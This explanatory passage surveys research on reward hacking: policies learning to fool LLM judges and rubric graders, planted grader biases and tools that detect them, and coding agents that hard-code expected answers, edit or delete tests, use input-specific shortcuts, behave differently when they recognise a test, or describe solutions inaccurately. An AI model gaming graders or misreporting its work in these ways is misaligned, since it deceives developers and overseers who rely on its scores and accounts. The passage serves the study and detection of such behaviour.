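Using an answer key avoids relying on a reference grader that can be fooled. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems whose answers are single numbers. One model, Qwen3-4B, served as both policy and judge. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and then judged them without seeing the correct answer. Zhou then trained it on pairs of accepted and rejected answers by direct preference optimisation. Zhou turned off the policy's usual step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low, so that there were many wrong answers to exploit.

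On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94% on average over three runs, while accuracy fell from 21% to 20%. In a control experiment, Zhou used the same method and data but rewarded correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so the judge's errors had caused the inflated pass rate.

The formula for an expected pass rate, $p = a\theta + f(1-\theta)$, limits how large this gap can be. With $\theta$ as the policy's accuracy, $a$ as the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and $f$ as its false-acceptance rate,

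$$p - \theta = f(1-\theta) - (1-a)\theta \;\le\; 1-\theta$$

A judge cannot wrongly accept more answers than the policy gets wrong. At an accuracy of about 0.2, the limit is 0.8, and the measured gap was 0.735. When Qwen3-4B could reason step by step and started with 84% of its answers correct, the limit was 0.16 and the gap was 0.09. The limit holds for any judge, so it gives the largest possible inflation rather than the likely amount. It implies that the danger is greatest on tasks the policy usually fails.

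The wrong answers that fooled Qwen3-4B also fooled judges that were not used in the training. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

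Even the strict panel of three, which rejected an answer if any member did, accepted 55% of the errors, and the average over all three runs was 65%. If its members had made mistakes independently, the panel would have accepted 47% instead of 55%, so most of its weakness came from their high individual error rates. Training with the panel as the grader did not change accuracy, but it raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

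*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tested judges that were separate from the policy, also on GSM8K and without reference answers. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against eight judges, in 12 combinations. The judges' acceptance rate rose in all 11 combinations for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 points. With OLMo-2-1B, the most easily fooled judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. The errors in accepted solutions were often small. In one, every step was right except the last, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

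Studies like Wang's need a control experiment to tell whether the judge is the reason a policy fails to improve. In Wang's control, rewarding correct answers raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judges were probably the reason it had not improved before. The 0.5B policy made no detectable gain even when rewarded for correct answers, so its failure to improve under the judges is not evidence against them.

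Accuracy during training can also overstate how much a policy has improved. Under a 7B Qwen judge, the share of correct answers among the smaller policy's training samples rose from 23% to 47%. Most of the rise that Wang checked came from the policy becoming less random and giving its most probable answers more often, though those answers were hardly more accurate than before.

Within each family of models, policies fooled the larger judge less. But judges of similar size from different families were not equally reliable. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start of training. Late in training, the 7B Qwen judge accepted 47% of the smaller policy's wrong answers, an 8B Llama judge 76%, and a 7B OLMo judge 89%.

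### Answering before judging

Zhou also made the judge much harder to fool by requiring it to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and to accept the policy's answer only if the two matched. When the judge was only told to solve the problem itself and to reject the answer if uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. With the new requirement, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the policy's answer the whole time. This test used only 128 questions, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. In a larger test on 1,319 questions, the judge did not see the policy's answer until it had solved the problem. It accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

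Zhou's explanation is that a judge looking at a finished answer rates how plausible it seems, and training makes wrong answers more plausible. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. This cannot happen more often than the judge is wrong, so

$$f \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's own accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong. Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at 7%. The actual rate is lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. The 71.9% is far above the limit, so the judge that Zhou had merely told to solve the problem cannot have been working independently.

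This bound depends on the judge, not the policy, so further training cannot raise the false acceptance rate above it as long as the judge's answers stay independent. When Zhou used the method as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs. The better grader prevented reward hacking, but the policy's accuracy did not improve.

The experiment gave the judge a large advantage. The same model solved 93% of the problems as a judge and about 20% as a policy, because Zhou had restricted the policy's reasoning. Part of the improvement may come from the extra working the judge does before it decides, rather than from its independence.

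The method, which makes the judge commit to its own solution before grading, fails when the judge cannot solve the task. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and let a judge pick one program per problem. Zhou then measured the gap between the judge's pass rate and the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests. When Qwen3-1.7B was also the judge, committing first widened the gap from 59 to 64 percentage points. With an 8B judge, it narrowed the gap from 38 to 23 points. The strict version of the method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, which rules out essays and most customer service replies.

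### Which flaws a policy finds

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never exploits. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* tested whether one can predict which flaw a policy will exploit first. It used 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answer that some judges accept, and based the prediction on how many rewards the policy would get from each flaw at the start of training. If a policy writes 256 answers per step, uses a phrase in 2% of them, and the judge accepts that phrase 60% of the time, the policy gets about 3 rewards per step from it. It gets about 1.2 from a phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time but that appears in only 0.5% of answers.

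In the main experiment, policies exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. In all 12, the first flaw they exploited was the one with the highest expected number of rewards, but in only 6 was it the one that the judge accepted most often. Greater accuracy on ordinary answers did not make a judge harder to exploit. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs, and the other in one of three.

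All 12 cases occurred on problems that the original policy rarely solved. GRPO reinforces a false acceptance much more strongly on such problems. A meaningless answer that is the only one of eight to pass gets an advantage of about 2.47, but if seven of the eight pass, each passing answer gets only about 0.35. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides the sum of squared deviations by seven instead of eight.)

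The researchers had to plant the flaws by adding such answers to the policy's earlier training data. The original policy produced only 19 of them in 174,760 answers, and three runs without planted flaws showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The result therefore predicts which flaw comes first once a policy already shows several, but not how often one appears in ordinary training.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an unplanned case of a model learning to exploit its judge. In one of the 16 combinations of model and reward that Su compared, Qwen3-4B trained on factual questions with GPT-4o as the judge. After about 400 steps, its score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions outside the training data, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. In a sample of 150 answers from the end of training, GPT-4o marked 31.3% as correct, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer.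 The policy had learned to write long answers with headings, bullet points and made-up sections of "key context". Because the same judge graded SimpleQA, the policy could exploit the same weakness there, even though the questions were new to it.

To test whether layout was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullets to other models' answers without changing the content. Their scores rose by 7 to 13 points, although GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers. Su then replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line prompt for checking only whether two answers mean the same thing, and has not seen the problem again. The problem had appeared in only one of 16 runs, so its absence since then is weak evidence that the new prompt is safer.

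Results can vary by chance even when the set-up stays the same. Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment five times with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs while accuracy stayed flat, and it did not rise in the other two. Most of the experiments on judges ran each combination only two to four times, so a combination that showed no reward hacking may have avoided it by chance.

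### Larger policies

The policies in all these experiments had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models that developers train. The evidence on how size affects reward hacking is mixed. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both overoptimised by about the same amount. In Raychev and colleagues' experiments with a reasoning judge, the 8B policy reached its best reference score after about 130 steps and the 4B policy after about 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best when measurement ended at about 460. This could mean that larger policies find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but the experiments included only one policy of each size, and the reference grader is itself a language model.

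## Training experiments with rubrics

A rubric's narrow criteria should be easier to judge correctly than overall quality, which would leave a policy fewer grading errors to exploit. In experiments, training with rubrics has often produced better policies than training with a single overall mark. But policies still learn to exploit graders that use rubrics, and a rubric can reward worse answers even when the grader applies it correctly.

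### Gains from rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared grading with rubrics to asking the judge for a mark from 1 to 10. The policy trained with rubrics scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA Diamond, in relative terms. GPT-4o-mini also graded HealthBench, so part of the larger gain may come from the policy exploiting the judge's errors. The smaller gain is more trustworthy because GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with known answers.

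A further experiment, with training and test questions both from HealthBench, shows where the gain came from.

| What the judge received, besides the question and the reply | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

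A reference answer or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer added 12. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also reports that human-written rubrics beat plain judge scores on every benchmark it used.

The size of the gain depends on the judge and on the length limit for answers. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) repeated the rubric training with Qwen3-4B-Base and five different judges. On the English part of HealthBench, the untrained model scored 25.7% and the trained policies scored between 29.6% and 33.9%. The policy trained with gpt-oss-120b as judge scored 32.2% with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On a subset of 1,000 questions with a limit of 1,024 tokens, 97% of its answers reached the limit and it scored 20.8%, below the untrained model's 26.6%.

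Gains can also shrink when a different model does the grading. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash supplied the training rewards. When it graded answers to 81 validation prompts, the number of perfect answers rose from 21 before training to 30 after. With GPT-5.4-mini as the grader, the number rose from 25 to 26, but that model graded newly sampled answers, so some of the difference may be chance.

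The best evidence of real improvement comes from human experts. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the grader. The grader checked each plan against ten criteria, which were drawn from a published paper and hidden from the model being trained, and against general guidelines such as having no overlooked flaws. Twenty-five experts compared the trained and original models' plans for 100 machine learning problems, with three assigned to each. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave it an average of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the original. But they more often found the original's plan clearer and more feasible.

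Two precautions probably helped. Plans had grown much longer in early runs, so the researchers penalised any plan over 750 words. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet grade plans throughout training. The training grader's scores kept rising, but Claude's began to diverge from them at about step 120, so the researchers had the experts judge the policy from step 100.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from grading errors. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they trained once with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 served as the reference grader. The panel checked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any gap between its score and the training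 grader's came from how they applied the criteria.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had just begun to credit and asked how many of them the whole panel rejected. The exploitation rate is

$$\frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

where $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J$ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. The sums run over all criteria and test prompts.

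The example below uses five criteria from one of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics, for a question about how much bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood is too acidic. The verdicts are invented.

| Criterion | Weight | Training grader, 25 steps ago | Training grader, now | Panel members who accept it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the right formula for the dose | 5 | No credit | Credit | 3 of 3 |
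| Recommends a safe dose for the first four hours | 5 | Credit | Credit | 3 of 3 |
| Explains that a partial dose avoids overcorrection | 4 | No credit | Credit | 0 of 3 |
| Shows the calculation step by step | 3 | No credit | Credit | 1 of 3 |
| Interprets the patient's base deficit | 2 | No credit | No credit | 0 of 3 |

Three criteria are newly credited, with weights of 5, 4 and 3, for a total of 12. The whole panel rejects only the one with weight 4, so the exploitation rate is 4/12, or 33%. If two rejections were enough, the rate would be 7/12, or 58%. Requiring a unanimous panel therefore gives a cautious estimate.

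With the weak grader, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical prompts with the weak grader, also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies still earned higher scores from the panel.

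The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy exploits the grader no more than before. Suppose that in every 25 steps the grader wrongly begins to credit 2% of all criteria, while real improvements account for another 3%. The rate is then 2/5, or 40%. If real improvements slow to 1%, the rate rises to 2/3, or 67%, even though the grader makes no more new errors than before. The weak grader's score kept rising after the panel's had levelled off, which is stronger evidence of exploitation. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps and had slipped to 0.36 by step 450.

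HealthBench scores followed a similar pattern. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training grader nor a panel member, graded the medical policies' answers to 1,000 questions.

| Training step | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The policy trained with the weak grader lost about a fifth of its gain after step 200, but it still finished well above the original model. Training with a grader that has many exploitable errors can therefore still improve a policy. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one policy in each setting, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

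The decline has appeared in other experiments with the same weak grader. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics and tested it on the hardest HealthBench questions. GPT-4o-mini's score for the model rose to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. When they trained on science rubrics, Claude's score for the model on a set of research questions fell from a peak of 67.5% to about 46%. If Claude were just stricter by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower but would rise and fall with GPT-4o-mini's. The divergence therefore suggests that the model learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's errors, unless Claude's own errors changed as the model's answers did.

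Rubrics also failed to prevent exploitation in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, whose policies had deceived gpt-oss-120b with invented rules. The researchers gave rubrics written by gpt-oss-120b to a 14B judge that produced only a mark, and the policies still learned to exploit the judge.

### How graders misapply criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the training grader gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 described each error in one sentence, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds. The examples again come from the bicarbonate question.

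| Kind of error | Share of cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a dose and a time period, and the answer gives only the dose |
| Treating something implied as if it were stated | 34.6% | The answer recommends a small first dose, and the grader infers the reason for it |
| Matching the topic but not the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer discusses bicarbonate treatment in general, and the grader counts this as the specific recommendation |

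The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both graders, in both subjects and throughout training. Clearer instructions may not help much with the most common kind, because the graders' prompt already included an instruction to refuse credit if any part of a criterion was missing.

The classification assumes that the panel was right. GPT-5.4, which was a member of the panel, was instructed to explain why the training grader "was fooled", so it had no way to report that the panel had been too strict. The panel's agreement with human experts is also well short of perfect, so the training grader was probably right to give credit in some of the 53,447 cases.

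### Correct grading with an incomplete rubric

Better grading cannot fix a rubric that omits something important. To test for this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong grader. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

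The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the same comparison on HealthBench questions, which the policy had not trained on.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
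| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

This is probably because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify nearly 13,000 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Criteria that require something to be present, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the answer to be free of errors or to avoid something carried 8.6%. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than foreseeing every way an answer could mislead or wander off the subject.

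The policy changed in the direction these weights favour. The share of presence criteria it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share rose most for safety disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues stress that this evidence is correlational. They did not test the explanation directly by rebalancing the rubrics and training again, but they did compare answers to the same prompt at different points in training. Longer answers met more presence criteria (correlation 0.53) but no more of the other criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims, although the proportion of claims that were false did not rise.

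This last result affects how to read the fall in factual correctness. The judges' instructions tied that rating to the number of false claims. An answer with one false claim in ten should get about 5, and an answer with three in thirty about 3, even though the share of false claims is the same. Under the instructions, a long list with several errors should also score below a short, accurate answer. A patient might well agree, but the judges were following a standard written for them, much as they do with a rubric.

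The judges without the rubric are also language models, and the same three models gave opposite verdicts depending on their instructions. No doctors or patients compared the answers. On HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote, the trained policy scored well above the original model. Judges without the rubric still favoured the original there, but only on 57% of the questions with a clear winner under both methods. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can do better by its rubric and worse by another reasonable standard, but not which standard is closer to what people want.

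The human study by Goel and colleagues offers a partial check. Experts preferred the trained model overall, under a word limit that kept the plans from growing, but they disliked unnecessary complexity. The training grader did not detect this fault. It rated the plans as increasingly economical during training, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated them as less so.

The overall rating from judges without the rubric fell less after training with a stronger grader. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak grader and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points respectively.

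Adding a few negative criteria may not be enough. Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics included "pitfall" items that described common mistakes, but removing these items left the trained policy's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%. The researchers suggest that the model writing the rubrics could not predict which mistakes mattered. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in rubrics before training.

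### A stopping signal without a reference grader

Running three frontier models on every criterion is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore developed the self-internalization gap, a measure computed only from the policy's own probabilities, to detect when the policy has stopped improving.

At each checkpoint, the researchers show the policy a prompt together with its rubric and sample ten answers. They then calculate how probable the policy finds each answer with the rubric in view and how probable it finds the same answer from the prompt alone. The gap is

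$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left(\ell_{\text{prompt}} - \ell_{\text{rubric}}\right)$$

where each $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. Suppose the policy gives the tokens a typical probability of 0.60 with the rubric and 0.50 without it. The gap is ln(0.50) − ln(0.60), or −0.18. If training raises the second figure to 0.55, the gap narrows to −0.09. A gap near zero means that the policy already writes, unprompted, much as it would if it could see the criteria.

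The method works because a model follows criteria much better when it can read them. On medical prompts, the panel gave the original model 0.25 without the rubric and 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions. Its answers with the rubric therefore set a high standard for its ordinary answers. This standard did not fall during training with the weak grader, where the researchers were most worried that it would.

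In all four runs, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, and it reached its best point within 100 steps of the panel's. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it gave no warning of this. Stopping on time brought only a modest benefit, though. Across the three sizes of policy trained on medical prompts with the weak grader, stopping at the training grader's peak lost between 0.45 and 1.81 points of the panel's score, while stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13.

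The gap cannot be used to detect an incomplete rubric, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that is trying to satisfy that rubric. In both runs with the strong grader, the gap was still narrowing near the end of training, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's answers.

### Planting biases in a judge

Policies sometimes exploit a judge's biases openly. Early in training for *AdvancedIF* (2025), a project on following complex instructions, the policy began adding lines such as "all instructions are followed" to its answers, which misled the rubric grader. The developers report that they solved the problem by adding two criteria telling the grader to look for such tricks.

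Most exploitation is harder to recognise, because nobody knows all of a judge's biases or when a policy begins to use them. Wang and colleagues therefore added biases that they had chosen themselves in their work on rubric-based training. One Qwen3.5-27B judge scored answers against the rubric. A second checked only for a chosen feature and added a bonus of 0.5 if it was present. The policy, Qwen3-4B, received the sum, but the researchers could track the two scores separately.

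The experiments tested four features (particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a rigid format) on two sets of training data. Exploitation was considered to start at the first step where the bonus had raised the total clearly above the rubric score and the feature was common among top-scoring answers. The table covers the six runs, out of eight, in which this happened.

| Training data | Feature that earned the bonus | Odds ratio in the first 60 steps | Exploitation begins at step |
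|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instruction following | Rigid format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health conversations | Phrases of blessing | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health conversations | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio measures whether a feature tends to accompany good answers. If a feature appears in 20% of good answers and 33% of the rest, the odds are 0.25 and 0.5, and the ratio is 0.5. In both datasets, the policy exploited a feature sooner when its ratio was higher. Wang and colleagues suggest that while early training is still improving the answers, it also reinforces whatever tends to accompany good ones. There were only six runs, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of the bonus.

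Once exploitation begins, its speed of spread seems to depend on how easily the policy can produce the feature. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B for each feature, it produced the rigid format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. The rigid format was also the only feature that spread slowly.

The harm from exploitation varied widely. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. The policies that exploited particular words and phrases of blessing scored 44.4 and 43.2, so they missed much of that gain but stayed slightly above the original model. The policy that learned to praise itself fell to 36.1.

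Because Wang and colleagues knew when exploitation began, they could also test ways of detecting it. They built an agent that reads training logs, compares early answers with late ones, and runs its own statistical analyses to find when a suspicious pattern took hold. It had access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and total scores, but not the separate bonus. Its estimates for the six runs were off from the reference points by 20 steps on average. Claude Code, a general coding agent, was off by 33 steps when it used the same underlying model and by 46 with Claude Opus. A simpler monitor, which examined samples one at a time from 16 points in training, found nothing in three of the six runs. Praise or a blessing can look harmless in a single answer and become suspicious only when it spreads through later ones.

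All six logs in this comparison contained exploitation, so the comparison measures how well the tools identify when the exploitation began, but not how often they would raise a false alarm. Each run also had a single planted bias with a large bonus, which is probably easier to spot than the many small biases of an ordinary judge.

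## Coding agents that pass tests without doing the task

A confident tone or an invented rule cannot make a wrong answer pass a code test, so developers often treat tests as the safest graders. But tests check only the code's results, and only on a limited number of cases.

A test result can differ from the result of a more careful check for four reasons. Suppose a shop asks a coding agent to write a function that calculates refunds, then tests it on three orders.

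| Reason for the gap | Example | Effect on the pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating | The agent writes the three expected amounts into the code | Too high |
| Weak tests | The agent forgets about discounts, and none of the three orders has one | Too high |
| Tests that reject valid work | The tests call the function by a name that the shop never mentioned | Too low |
| Quality that the tests don't measure | The amounts are right, but the code duplicates a function the shop already has | Too high, as a measure of usable work |

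The pass rate alone cannot separate these cases. Someone has to examine the code, the tests, or the transcript of what the agent did.

### Cheating on contest problems

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested agents on 154 hard programming contest problems in a setting that made cheating easy. Each agent had ten minutes and could read and edit the tests and the script that ran them. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent.

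To detect cheating, they checked whether solutions that passed the visible tests failed the hidden ones, looked for changes to the test files, and had LLM judges classify each final program. A person then reviewed the suspicious cases. Nine of the problems turned out to be faulty, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid answers. The table covers the other 145.

| Outcome | Codex (GPT-5) | Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4) | Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
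|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but wrong | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Wrote or read in the expected answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Changed the test files before testing | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Used a shortcut that works only for some inputs | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Deleted the test files after passing | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

Claude Code's 20.7% corresponds to 30 shortcut solutions, 24 of which failed even the visible tests. A typical one solved small inputs properly and printed 0 for all large ones. Of the 70 Claude Code solutions that passed the visible tests, 61 were honest and correct, 6 were shortcuts, 1 contained expected answers, and 2 were honest attempts that failed a hidden test. About 13% of its passes (9 of 70) were therefore undeserved, compared with 2 of 114 for Codex and 1 of 92 for Gemini CLI.

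Cheating was much more common on the nine faulty problems, where an honest solution often could not pass. Codex hard-coded expected answers on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. With so few problems, Codex's underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%, but even 14% is far above its rate on the sound problems.

If no honest solution can pass a task's tests, only exploits earn a reward during training. GRPO strongly reinforces a rollout that passes when the rest of its group fails, so a faulty task can teach a policy to cheat even if most of the other tasks are sound.

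### How well the detection methods worked

Hidden tests were an unreliable check for cheating and shortcuts. Across the three agents and all 154 problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. Seven of these involved cheating, three were shortcuts, and four were honest solutions that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Three of Claude Code's other shortcuts passed every test, because the problem's tests contained too few of the inputs that would have exposed them. Claude Code also sometimes cheated by writing in answers to only a few tests and failed the others, so there was no pass to investigate.

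Changes to the test files were easy to detect but were a poor guide to whether the solution was correct. Only Gemini CLI changed them. It deleted the files five times after passing the tests, probably as routine cleanup, and once edited the test script even though its solution passed the original.

The LLM judges did best. On the sound problems, GPT-4.1 and an older Claude Sonnet model matched the human reviewers' verdicts every time, and GPT-5 made one mistake, a false alarm. On the faulty problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two cases of cheating. The judges had no access to the tests, so when a program reproduced a test's incorrect expected answer, the output looked like an ordinary error.

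These judges had two advantages over the judges that policies fooled in training experiments. Nobody had trained the agents to satisfy them, and contest programs are short. Gabor and colleagues cite other research in which judges did much worse on SWE-bench, where the agent works in a large codebase. The comparison with human review is also incomplete, because people examined only 27 suspicious cases in detail and spot-checked some of the rest. Cheating that escaped every automatic method would probably not appear in the results.

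### Cheating in government tests

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman reported how often models had cheated in past tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. They define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the task should measure and how the evaluators built it. According to CAISI's *Background*, this definition applies whether or not the model broke a stated rule or should have known better, because the measurement is wrong either way.

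CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it had three language models review each one against a rubric of known kinds of cheating and rate their confidence from 1 to 10 (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). It counted detections with an average confidence of at least 5, and people confirmed every successful case. CAISI found that the models were more reliable when they also had the intended solution.

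| Benchmark | Kind of cheating | Attempts that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (security puzzles) | Finding published solutions online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up newer versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or adding code just for the tests | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's own version) | Crashing a server without using the intended vulnerability | At least 4.8% |

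The rates behind these averages differ widely between models and tasks. When five models each attempted 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o4-mini accounted for all five cases of gaming the tests and o3 for both successful lookups, according to CAISI. On CVE-Bench, several models found the same loopholes in particular tasks, so a few badly built tasks can explain much of the 4.8%.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. o4-mini edited the test files on eight SWE-bench tasks but gained nothing, because the scoring software restores the original files before grading. Every model tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench puzzle, but none succeeded. A low rate of successful cheating can therefore be due more to a well-protected grader than to a model that rarely tries to cheat.

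### Rates for newer models

Developers publish some rates of reward hacking in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. These rates are hard to compare because the tasks and detection methods differ. The evaluation nonprofit METR, for instance, found that o3 exploited the grader in 30.4% of attempts at one set of tasks and 0.7% at another.

Even on the same tasks, the measured rate of reward hacking can depend on the detection method. Gabor and colleagues cite a comparison from the 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic used coding problems it considered prone to reward hacking. Claude Sonnet 4's rate was 5% when measured by failures on hidden tests and 14% when measured by a classifier. Sonnet 4.5's rate was 1% on both measures. Gabor and colleagues object that Anthropic gave no data on the classifier's accuracy and did not make clear whether the percentages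 covered all attempts or only those that passed the visible tests.

Another method is to set tasks that have no honest solution, so that a pass is itself evidence of an exploit. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, gives these rates:

| Impossible tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding, with an instruction against hacking | 20.0% | 37.5% |
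| Operating a computer's graphical interface | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| The same, with an instruction against hacking | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The instruction roughly halved Mythos Preview's hacking rate on coding tasks. It reduced Opus 4.6's rate by less on those tasks, and Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the instruction than without it on the interface tasks. These figures don't estimate how often the models cheat in ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists.

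Monitoring of real use finds much lower rates, though of a different behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or permission checks to finish a user's task in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked. Most of those completions presumably gave the model no reason to bypass anything, whereas every impossible task does.

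Newer models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports results from an unfinished benchmark of tasks with tempting shortcuts. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in about 30%. In one environment, adding a sentence that described it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative. If the effect holds beyond this one environment, a low cheating rate on a recognisable test is weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

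The same post says that when peralice first read the transcripts, the grader seemed to have wrongly accused Fable 5.2 of cheating, because the model's account of its solutions sounded honest. But the numbers in the code differed from those the model had described by enough to matter. A reviewer needs to check the agent's account against the code.

### Tests that reject valid work

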